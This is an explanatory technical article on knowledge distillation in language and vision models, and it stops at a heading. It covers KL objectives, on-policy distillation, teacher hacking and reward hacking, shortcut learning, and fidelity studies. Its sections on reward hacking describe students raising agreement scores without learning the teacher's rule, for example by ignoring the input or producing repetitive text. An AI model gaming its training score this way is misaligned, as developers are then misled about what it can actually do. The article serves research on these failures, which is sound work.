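# Reward Hacking and Shortcut Learning in Models Trained to Imitate Other Models

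## How one model is trained to imitate another

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Only the student's weights change during training. Developers use distillation mostly to transfer the abilities of a large, expensive model to a smaller one. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists other uses, such as combining several specialist models into one. In every case, the training score measures only how closely the two models' outputs agree, so a student can score well even if it produces those outputs in a very different way from the teacher.

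Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a large model might give 0.90 to "Canberra" and 0.07 to "Sydney", while a small one might give 0.40 and 0.50. Distillation adjusts the small model's weights over millions of such texts to bring its probabilities closer to the large model's.

When a student model learns to drive a car, the teacher is a skilled driver or a planning program with a full map. Researchers in robotics and driving usually call this teacher the expert. The student receives camera images and outputs a steering angle. It trains on recordings that pair camera images with the expert's actions.

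Both students are policies, which are rules that give a probability to each possible next action in a given situation. The car's actions are movements of the wheel and pedals. The language model's actions are tokens, and its situation is the prefix, which is all the text before the next token. In both cases, the student's actions affect the situations it encounters next, because turning the wheel changes the camera's view and choosing a token adds it to the prefix.

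### Hard and soft targets

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, $z(a\mid h)$ for every token $a$ after a prefix $h$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\frac{\exp\big(z(a\mid h)/\tau\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(z(b\mid h)/\tau\big)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At $\tau=1$ their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09; at $\tau=2$ they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A higher temperature flattens the distribution without changing the order of the tokens, so the relative probabilities the teacher gives to less likely tokens have more influence on training.

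Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, distinguish hard from soft distillation. In the hard form the student learns only which token the teacher chose. In the soft form it learns from the teacher's full distribution, which also records that "Sydney" was a more plausible mistake than "Paris". The usual soft loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_S$ for the student, it splits into two parts:

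$$-\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid h)\log \pi_S(a\mid h)=H\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid h)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The teacher's entropy doesn't depend on the student, so training can lower only the other term, the KL divergence from teacher to student.

Hard and soft targets can train the student toward the same probabilities. If the teacher writes its responses by sampling from its own probabilities, and the student trains to predict each sampled token, the average loss over many samples has the same minimum as the soft loss, though single samples are noisier. If the teacher instead always supplies its most likely token, the student does best by giving "Canberra" a probability of 1, which doesn't match the teacher's probabilities.

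### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on which comes first. The two versions are

$$\text{forward: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi_S)=\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid h)\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid h)}{\pi_S(a\mid h)}$$

$$\text{reverse: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)=\sum_a \pi_S(a\mid h)\log\frac{\pi_S(a\mid h)}{\pi_T(a\mid h)}$$

Forward and reverse KL both equal zero only when the teacher's and student's distributions are identical. They differ in which model's probabilities weight the average. Forward KL uses the teacher's, so it heavily penalizes a student that gives almost no probability to something the teacher often does. Reverse KL uses the student's, so it penalizes putting real probability on tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. Reverse KL penalizes the student comparatively little for dropping one of the teacher's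 alternatives altogether.

Small numbers make the difference plain. Let the teacher give three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and compare two imperfect students.

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (spread out) | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 (concentrated) | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL ranks the spread-out student higher, although a third of the time that student produces a token the teacher almost never does. Reverse KL ranks the concentrated student higher, even though it almost never produces a token that the teacher produces half the time. Song and Zheng illustrate the same effect with curves. When the teacher's distribution has two separate peaks and the student's can have only one, forward KL spreads the student across both peaks and the valley between them, while reverse KL places it on one peak. The choice matters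 only when the student can't match the teacher exactly, which is nearly always the case for a small student of a large teacher.

### Matching only the top tokens

Vocabularies are large (151,646 tokens for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba), so comparing the probabilities of all tokens at every position takes a lot of compute. Many developers therefore compare only the $k$ tokens with the highest probability, called the top $k$. The extreme case is top-1, which uses only the most probable token. Top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which student and teacher have the same most probable token, is also a common way of reporting how good an imitation is. It doesn't measure confidence, so a teacher that gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49% agrees perfectly with a student that gives them 99% and 1%.

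Someone has to decide whose top $k$ to use. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* takes the teacher's top tokens for forward KL and the student's for reverse KL, and notes that the two give different results on the same text. The usual procedure then rescales both models' probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the chosen set $\mathcal{S}$, and computes the divergence there:

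$$\bar\pi(a\mid h)=\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\sum_{b\in \mathcal{S}}\pi(b\mid h)},\qquad \text{loss}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi_S\,\|\,\bar\pi_T)$$

The rescaling can hide a difference in how much total probability the two models give the compared tokens. Suppose the student's top two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and the teacher gives the same tokens 0.02 and 0.01. After rescaling, the probabilities are two thirds and one third for both models, so the loss is zero even though the teacher puts 97% of its probability on other tokens. Real sets contain more than two tokens, and the difference is usually much smaller. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the tokens in both models' top-$k$ lists held 97% to 99% of the probability in the successful training runs it examined.

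### One step of on-policy distillation

So far the text has come from the teacher or from a fixed collection, so the student gets no guidance in situations that its own outputs create. A student model learning to drive that drifts slightly towards the kerb sees a view that the expert's recordings never contained, steers worse there, and drifts further. Song and Zheng recount a bound on this effect from work on imitation in control. If the student errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states, its shortfall relative to the expert over $T$ steps can in the worst case grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$, so a drive ten times as long can have a shortfall a hundred times as large. In the DAgger algorithm, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, the expert supplies the action it would take in the situations the student actually reaches. The worst-case shortfall then grows more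 slowly with $T$, provided that the expert can recover from the student's mistakes and the student learns to imitate it in those situations.

On-policy distillation applies the idea to language models. The student generates text and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes working code and breaks the procedure into a few operations. Once the teacher is loaded, a training step runs as follows.

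1. The student receives a prompt and samples a response $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, called a rollout. The software records the log-probability the student gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the rollout in a single pass and returns its own log-probability for each of the same tokens. It writes nothing itself.
3. The software subtracts one from the other to get the advantage of each token, $A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid h_t)$.
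4. An update from reinforcement learning makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

If the student assigned a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher assigns it 0.8, the advantage is $\log 4$, about 1.39, and the update raises the token's probability. If the student assigned 0.6 and the teacher assigns 0.06, the advantage is about −2.30, and the update lowers it. The next step begins by sampling new rollouts from the updated student.

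The company's worked example is a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a small Qwen3 model, treated it as arithmetic. The much larger teacher, which solves the puzzle, gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the phrases leading the student into the error. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the arithmetic before it. A token's score therefore measures agreement with the teacher *given everything before it*, and a false statement can get a perfect score once the preceding text has made it the natural continuation.

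A low score also does little to help the student find a better token. Song and Zheng explain that when an update lowers one token's probability, it raises the logits of the others in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. If the teacher favours a token that the student gives almost no probability, that token's logit barely rises.

Scoring only the sampled token takes little compute and is correct on average, but it is noisy. In *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared it with top-16 matching on seven mathematics benchmarks. A student with 4 billion parameters averaged 21.8% before training and 40.7% after training with either method. Meng and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement from the extra tokens to bias, because top-$k$ matching ignores tokens outside the set. They added a correction that uses the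 sampled token whenever it falls outside the top 16, and the student's average rose to 45.1%, compared with 47.7% for the teacher.

Who writes the training text and which divergence the loss uses are separate choices, though people often treat them as one. Most on-policy distillation uses reverse KL. But *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a comparison on student-written answers to science questions in which forward KL gave better scores at most checkpoints and kept the student's outputs more varied. This is only one comparison on one dataset, but it is enough to show that pairing student-written text with reverse KL is a convention.

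### The teacher as a reward function

The update in the last step came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by raising a numerical reward. There is a reason it fits. Fix a prefix $h$ and split the logarithm in the reverse KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)=\sum_a\pi_S(a\mid h)\log\pi_S(a\mid h)-\sum_a\pi_S(a\mid h)\log\pi_T(a\mid h)$$

The first sum is minus the student's entropy. The second is the average log-probability that the teacher gives to tokens drawn from the student. Hence

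$$\min D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)\iff\max\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\big[\log\pi_T(a\mid h)\big]+H\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big\}$$

This has the form of a standard reinforcement learning problem, which is to maximise a reward plus an entropy bonus for staying varied. The reward for token $a$ is $r_T(h,a)=\log\pi_T(a\mid h)$. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, use this identity to describe the teacher as an implicit reward model. Because of the entropy bonus, the best student at that prefix copies the teacher's distribution exactly instead of always producing the teacher's most likely token.

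The same algebra justifies the advantage. Differentiate the reverse KL with respect to the student's weights $\theta$. One of the resulting terms is the derivative of $\sum_a\pi_S(a\mid h)$, which vanishes because probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\big[A(h,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_S(a\mid h)\big]$$

with $A(h,a)=\log\pi_T(a\mid h)-\log\pi_S(a\mid h)$. Raising and lowering sampled tokens according to their advantage is, on average, a step downhill on the reverse KL.

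The teacher's signal can be the only reward used in training. LMSYS (2026) describes training software that lets developers set the reward for solving the task to zero, so that the whole update comes from the teacher's signal. In a trial run with this setting, a student learned to produce shorter reasoning, as its teacher did, and maintained its performance.

All of this assumes *fixed prefixes*. Each update treats the text the student has already written as given, and Thinking Machines Lab's version credits a token only for its own score, not for the text it leads to. But the prefixes change between updates because the student that writes them changes. An exact copy of the teacher would have nothing to gain from this. An imperfect student can improve its average score either by responding more like the teacher to the prefixes it writes or by writing prefixes after which the teacher is easy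 to imitate.

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is probable under the teacher. This is correct, but text that is probable under the teacher is not necessarily good. Cui and colleagues found a student whose answers became long and repetitive as it fitted the teacher's preferences more closely.

### Why the method matters now

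Developers of leading open-weight models adopted on-policy distillation within about a year. Li and colleagues name Qwen3 (2025), MiMo and GLM-5 (both 2026) as models whose developers used it, and Fu, Huang and colleagues give a similar list. Much of its appeal is that it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. In figures that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces from the Qwen3 report, a student model began at 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of GPU time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800.

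*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a larger use. The developers first trained separate experts for fields such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KLs,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

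where $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th expert and $w_i$ its weight. DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary at each position, on the ground that single-token scores make training noisy and often unstable. When imitation is the step that assembles the final model, a flaw in how developers measure it reaches everyone who uses that model.

### Reward hacking and shortcuts

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while making that worse. Tiapkin and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Cui and colleagues describe reward hacking as "optimization succeeding at the wrong target". In distillation, the score measures how closely the student matches the teacher, but developers usually want correct answers, or a student that handles new problems as well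 as the teacher would.

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right outputs on the training data but fails when conditions change. If the expert only ever drove anticlockwise around an oval track, a student that always steers slightly left, whatever the camera shows, would match the expert closely but fail at the first right-hand bend. The score is accurate, since the student's steering on the oval really is close to the expert's, but more than one rule gets that score, and the training does not favour the one the expert follows. Reward hacking, by contrast, requires that the score can be high without its purpose being met. The two overlap when a developer takes a high agreement score as proof that the student has learned to do what the teacher does.

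### Three meanings of "the same"

"The student does the same as the teacher" can mean that the two give the same outputs on the tested inputs, that they would still respond alike if the inputs changed, or that they go through the same internal steps.

An example that Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan separates all three, with one small addition. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns 1 to 5. The obvious guess is that it returns whatever it receives. Given 6, however, it returns 126, because its rule is

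$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+n.$$

The product $(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)$ is zero for every whole number from 1 to 5, so the guess that the computer returns $n$ matched every tested output but was wrong for 6. A second computer could calculate the same product and add $(2n-n)$ instead of $n$. Both computers give the same answer for every input, such as 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8, so no one can tell them apart by their answers. They still calculate differently, because only the second doubles $n$ and then subtracts $n$.

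Cognitive scientists use terms from Zenon Pylyshyn's work in the 1980s for the two ends of this scale. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. For strong equivalence, Buller requires that every intermediate state of one procedure correspond to exactly one state of the other, and that whenever the first moves from one state to the next, the second move between the corresponding states. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* adds that both systems must build the procedure from the same basic operations. The chapter's example of weak equivalence is ELIZA, a 1960s program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote without meaning it to understand language, and that kept up a convincing conversation by fitting users' sentences into templates.

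Pylyshyn's two terms include no separate name for the middle meaning. In principle, weak equivalence covers every possible input, including changed ones, but in practice people claim it after testing only a sample. Centaur shows how misleading a sample can be. It is a language model trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, so its teacher was a human population. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur predicts behaviour on unfamiliar tasks better than models designed for those tasks, but that it often still fits people's choices after experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading. People read instructions, so a faithful imitation should have changed its answers.

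Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's strong standard is too strict for comparing a brain with a computer, and they propose a looser comparison of processes. Their objection is weaker for two language models, which generally share the same kinds of basic operation, but it still applies because a student with half as many layers as its teacher can't reproduce the teacher's computation state by state. To reasonably claim that the two models compute in the same way, one would have to specify which part of the computation is the same.

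None of the losses above compares the internal steps of the student and teacher. Tiapkin and colleagues note that if the training text covers everything the teacher could write, a loss of zero means that the student and teacher have the same output distributions. That would be weak equivalence on all such text, which is far more than any real training run achieves. The two computers that add $n$ and $(2n-n)$ would also be weakly equivalent, though they take different steps.

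## Why matching outputs does not settle how they are computed

A computer that outputs the numbers 1 to 5 when given those numbers could be returning its input or evaluating a long polynomial that gives the same answers. Training data can likewise fail to show which rule a model has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on new data of the same kind. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. Training returns one of these models, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which.

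Distillation is underspecified when several features of the input predict the teacher's output equally well. The student can then reach the same loss by using any of them, or a mixture.

### Two features and one loss

Suppose a teacher model classifies animals as cows or camels by shape alone. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for a cow's shape and $-1$ for a camel's, and let $x_2$ be $+1$ for a grassy background and $-1$ for sand. The teacher's logit for "cow" is $2x_1$, so it gives a cow-shaped animal a 0.88 probability of being a cow. The student's logit is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. In the training pictures every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so $x_1=x_2$ and the student's logit is $(w_1+w_2)x_1$. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 therefore matches the teacher exactly on these pictures.

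| Weights (shape, background) | "Cow" for a cow on grass | "Cow" for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 (the teacher's rule) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0, 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three have a KL divergence of zero from the teacher on the training pictures. Soft targets don't help here, because training on the teacher's 0.88 instead of the bare label "cow" gives the student the teacher's confidence but not the reason for it.

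The training procedure settles the matter instead. With $p_S$ and $p_T$ for the probabilities that student and teacher give to "cow", the gradients of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=(p_S-p_T)\,x_1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=(p_S-p_T)\,x_2.$$

Since $x_1=x_2$ in every training picture, both weights always move by the same amount, and a student that starts with both at zero ends with both at 1. If the background signal is stronger, with values of $\pm3$ instead of $\pm1$, its weight moves three times as fast, and the student ends with weights of 0.2 and 0.6. The background then supplies 1.8 of the logit's 2, and a cow on sand gets a probability of only 0.17. The student relies mostly on the background because that weight grows faster, even though relying on the other feature could give the same loss. Neural networks show a related tendency, called simplicity bias,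 to rely on whichever feature gives the simplest rule, even if another feature predicts just as well.

A few pictures of cows on sand would remove the ambiguity, because only the teacher's own weights fit both kinds of picture. But if such pictures make up 1% of the data, the student may take a long time to reach the teacher's weights, because only that 1% pushes the two weights apart.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known problem, in which the misleading feature improves the score. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks could carry information that the rest of the image lacked, so the best model for that data had to use them, and every well-trained model would share the flaw. Underspecified models can have different flaws, and D'Amour and colleagues found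 that models identical except for their random seed could rely on different shortcuts and fail on different tests.

### Students that miss even the outputs

The students in the table match their teacher perfectly in training, but real students often fail to. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) separated fidelity (how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's) from accuracy (how often the student is right), two measures that people had often conflated. In some of their experiments, the teacher was a single network with the same architecture as the student, so a perfect match was possible.

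Stanton and colleagues began with an easy case. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small network trained on only 200 images to read handwritten digits, with about 85% accuracy. They trained the student on the teacher's outputs for the 60,000 images of the MNIST digit collection and up to 697,932 more from a related collection. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set, including the teacher's mistakes. The harder case used ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Agreement stayed below 80%, even after they added synthetic images to the training set. The student was also more accurate than its teacher when the training set was small, and it became less accurate as its agreement with the teacher rose.

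A student can agree with its teacher without having learned from it. A model that is right 75% of the time and another that is right 95% of the time must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither has learned from the other. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues used the same procedure to train control students from an independent teacher, then measured how often they agreed with the original teacher. In many cases, the control students agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did. Much of an agreement rate such as 80% therefore arises because both models are often right.

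Stanton and colleagues tested two explanations for the low fidelity. One was that the training inputs were too few, or the wrong ones, to distinguish the teacher's function from others, which is underspecification. If so, more varied inputs should increase agreement. With a teacher made of five ResNet-56 networks, ordinary crops and flips gave 84.5% agreement on test images, and the best of the more elaborate methods, which blends pairs of images, gave 86%. Training on images not used to train the teacher gave about 85%.

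The other explanation was that training failed to produce a match even on the data it used. Agreement on the training images was almost perfect with crops and flips alone, but fell to 95% with 50,000 synthetic images added and to 60% with a heavy mixture of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes. Longer training helped only a little. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000.

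In a last experiment, Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture or less, training led to a poor solution. When they made up three eighths, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. The obstacle was that training from a random start did not find the perfect solution, even though one existed.

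They concluded that failed optimisation was the main cause, and the evidence for this is good in these networks. It also shows that adding data is an imperfect remedy, because extra inputs rule out more of the wrong functions but make the right one harder to fit. The gap also appeared outside small photographs. Agreement was 86% to 88% on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and 86% to 91% for networks that judged whether film reviews were positive.

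A student can beat its teacher only by departing from it, so low fidelity isn't always a fault. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023), by Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, argues that certain systematic departures are desirable. Still, the position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation succeeded.

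### Twenty times the teacher's data

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on datasets ranging from 2% to 20 times the size of the teacher's, drawn from a synthetic collection of about six million images. Fidelity stayed below 100% throughout, even when the student was larger than the teacher.

The exact ceiling means little, since Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they had not tuned the training settings for this experiment and that some students differed from their teachers in architecture. The shape of the curves is more informative. As the data grew, fidelity on training images and fidelity on new images approached the same value. The difference between them shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the student's data to the teacher's, so four times the data roughly halved it. The disagreement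 that remained with enough images therefore can't be due to a shortage of pictures of that kind. More pictures of the same kind would not have helped the cow student either, since every one would show a cow on grass.

They disagree with Stanton and colleagues on one point. Across datasets and amounts of data, the students that gained the most accuracy from distillation also had the largest increases in fidelity over a student trained on ordinary labels. Both findings can be true. When data is scarce, the teacher has learned far more than the student could learn alone, so copying it improves the student's accuracy, but a student with the same data as its teacher has little to gain by copying.

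Lanzillotta and colleagues also compared the models' internal features, using a measure of whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Image models trained on the teacher's outputs resembled the teacher more than those trained on labels did. Among language models trained on books, students trained on the teacher's outputs often resembled it less than students trained without them.

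### Small divergence, different representations

A language model's last layer turns the prefix into a vector, and the logit of each token is the dot product of that vector with a vector belonging to the token. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Exactly equal outputs therefore fix the final representation up to such a transformation, but the earlier layers can still differ in number and design.

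Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the guarantee does not hold when the outputs are close but not identical. They constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while their linear similarity, on a measure where 1 is a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001.

A student can have a low KL divergence from its teacher and still get the relative probabilities of unlikely tokens wrong. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9989, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the student swaps the last two. The KL divergence is about 0.002. If both small probabilities were ten times smaller, the divergence would fall to about 0.0002, but the two logits would still be wrong by 2.3 each, because the ratio between the probabilities would be the same. These ratios reflect which alternatives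 the teacher represents as similar, but they barely affect KL divergence when the teacher is confident.

A loss that compares logits directly can prevent a student from matching the teacher's outputs with very different representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proved that a small enough distance between logits guarantees similar final representations. On a synthetic task, all students had an accuracy of 0.999, but their linear similarity to the teacher was 0.58 after training with KL divergence and 0.999 after training on logits. On pictures of birds, a linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's final layer. It did little better than chance (3%) on the KL students, but on one version of the logit students it came within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher.

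The experimental comparison is less conclusive than the theorem. On both datasets, the logit students also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained on KL, so part of the difference may come from KL training that did not fully minimize the divergence. The experiments also used small image models and looked only at the last layer.

### Which feature the student uses

None of these measurements identifies the rule a student follows. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, define a mechanism through what a model ignores. They treat each input as the product of hidden variables $z$, such as an object's shape and its background, which a process $g$ turns into an image. For a subset $I$ of those variables, a model $f$ uses mechanism $I$ on an example if

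$$f(g(z'))=f(g(z))\quad\text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I=z_I.$$

In words, the output stays the same however the other variables change. The teacher in the cow example uses the mechanism "shape" because changing the background never changes its output. On this definition, distillation transfers knowledge if the teacher and student give the same outputs after such changes, which is the middle sense of "the same" from the previous section.

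Applying the definition requires changing one variable at a time, so Wu and colleagues built their own data. In the "dominoes" set, each input joins a photograph from CIFAR-10 to a picture of a garment with the same class number. A box of random pixels can also cover part of the photograph, at a position that reveals the class. Each of these three cues can be present or absent, which gives seven datasets with at least one cue. They trained teachers and students on every pairing of these datasets, 49 in all, and tested each student on all seven versions.

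When the box was in both the teacher's and the student's data, the student learned to use the box almost perfectly and neglected the photograph. The teacher had the same bias, so the student copied it faithfully. With other combinations of data, it did not. If the teacher was trained on the box but not the garments, and the student's data contained both, the student could learn to classify by the garments. It then matched the correct answers the teacher had derived from the box, but used a rule the teacher did not have.

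The "parity" set consists of strings of bits. Control bits indicate which group of bits counts, and the correct answer is whether that group has an odd or even number of ones. A separate, shorter group serves as the shortcut. Wu and colleagues trained the teacher only on data in which the shortcut was useless, and varied how often it gave the right answer in the students' data. The students always learned the hard rule unless the shortcut worked in every example, in which case they never did. They needed more training to learn the rule when the shortcut worked more often. Both simple networks and a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, behaved this way, much as the cow example would predict.

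### Matching more than the outputs

Wu and colleagues tried two additions to the usual loss. Jacobian matching compares how the outputs respond to small changes in the input, by adding the penalty

$$\big\|J_S(x)-J_T(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to each input value. In the cow example this would settle everything. The derivatives of the teacher's logit are 2 for shape and 0 for background, and only a student with the same weights has the same derivatives.

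In practice the penalty did less. On the dominoes it made students somewhat more likely to pick up cues found only in the teacher's data and less likely to pick up cues found only in their own, but most of the effects were slight. When the two datasets held different cues, the divergence between teacher and student went up. On the parity task the penalty made students learn the hard rule faster if some examples separated it from the shortcut, but it did not get them to learn the rule when their data contained no such examples. This is probably because derivatives describe the effects of tiny changes to each training input, whereas replacing one garment with another or flipping a bit is a large change.

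The contrastive loss works on the features in the layer before the output. An auxiliary network predicts whether a pair of teacher and student features came from the same input, and the student is trained to make this prediction easy. Across the dominoes experiments, this gave the lowest divergence between teacher and student, and it strongly suppressed the box when only one of the two datasets contained it. It also lowered accuracy by about 40% and slowed training. Wu and colleagues stopped every run after a fixed number of passes and think longer training might restore the accuracy, but they did not test this. They also caution that the effects of both additions depend on the dataset, so neither is a general fix.

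### How far more varied inputs help

Language-model developers can easily vary the inputs, because a teacher gives probabilities for any text, including damaged text. Cai, Dong and colleagues tested this in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (November 2026) on students trained from scratch. For an early part of training, both models received altered inputs, and the student was trained to match the teacher's predictions on them. The alterations were random noise on each token, a blend of two documents, and a blend of neighbouring tokens. The rest of training used clean text.

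Blending neighbours worked best, lowering the loss on clean text by 0.025 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) for a student with 135 million parameters and by 0.020 nats for one with 500 million. These reductions are small, but distillation itself had lowered the smaller student's loss by only 0.017 nats compared with training without a teacher. The larger student's average accuracy on seven standard tasks rose by about one percentage point. Too much alteration made students worse than ordinary distillation did. Cai and colleagues did not test larger students.

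Without the teacher, adding noise produced only about a seventh of the gain. Altering only the teacher's input kept about 90% of the gain, while altering only the student's input kept about a third. Cai and colleagues suggest that noise obscures the unstable details of the teacher's predictions, so the student learns the patterns that remain.

That explanation implies that the student improves without copying the teacher more exactly, and another of their measurements is consistent with this. They nudged the input slightly in the direction of the noise and recorded how each model's predictions changed. The correlation between the student's change and the teacher's was at most about 0.03 for every student, whether or not it had trained with noise. The students had trained on the teacher's answers to billions of tokens, many of them altered, and still did not react to this kind of alteration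 as the teacher did. However, the test used random noise, so it does not show how the students would respond to a meaningful change, such as a different name or a reversed instruction. The loss that improved also measures how well the student predicts real text, which is accuracy in Stanton and colleagues' sense, not fidelity.

More varied inputs therefore narrow the gap when the rules that still fit give different outputs on them. A crop of a cow on grass usually shows both the cow and the grass, which may be why elaborate image alterations added only a point or two of agreement. In the parity task, a minority of examples in which the shortcut failed was eventually enough. But Wu and colleagues knew what the shortcut was because they had put it there. Nobody has a list of the features that happen to predict a large language model's outputs, so a developer has to guess which ones to separate.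 Even with a complete list, the developer could ensure only that two models react the same way to the same changes in input. The models could still use different circuits, which only a comparison of their internal workings can reveal.

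## Scoring well by predicting frequent outputs

The simplest shortcut is to ignore the input. Suppose a teacher sorts a company's emails, giving "complaint" the highest probability for 70% of them and "question" the highest for the other 30%. A student that can't read the emails can still match the teacher's top label 70% of the time by always answering "complaint".

### The best a student can do without the input

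Let $f(a)$ be the share of inputs for which $a$ is the teacher's top choice, and let $q(a)$ be the probability that the student outputs $a$. A student that can't use the input has the same $q$ for every email. If training gives it one point for each match with the teacher's top choice, its average reward is

$$\sum_a q(a)f(a)\;\le\;\max_a f(a).$$

The left side is a weighted average of the frequencies, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest when $q$ puts all its weight on the most frequent output. A student that answered "complaint" at random 70% of the time would match only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the labels.

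A loss based on log-probabilities has a different minimum. With the teacher's top choices as hard targets, the average loss is

$$-\sum_a f(a)\log q(a)=H(f)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\|\,q).$$

This is the same split as for the soft loss, and its KL term is zero when $q=f$. The best student that ignores the input therefore gives "complaint" a probability of 0.70 and "question" 0.30, for a loss of 0.61. Raising "complaint" to 0.99 would increase the loss to 1.39, because the loss on every "question" would then be very large. With soft targets, the best such student reproduces the teacher's average probabilities over all the emails.

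Reverse KL, the usual choice in on-policy distillation, falls between these two cases. Over a fixed set of inputs, the student that minimises it without using the input is

$$q(a)\propto\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_h\big[\log\pi_T(a\mid h)\big]\Big).$$

If the teacher gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99 on every email, this student answers "complaint" 86% of the time. At 0.999, it does so 94% of the time. As the teacher's confidence increases, minimising reverse KL brings the student closer to always giving the same answer. In all three cases, the student has learned only how common the labels are.

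### When the target is the model's own majority answer

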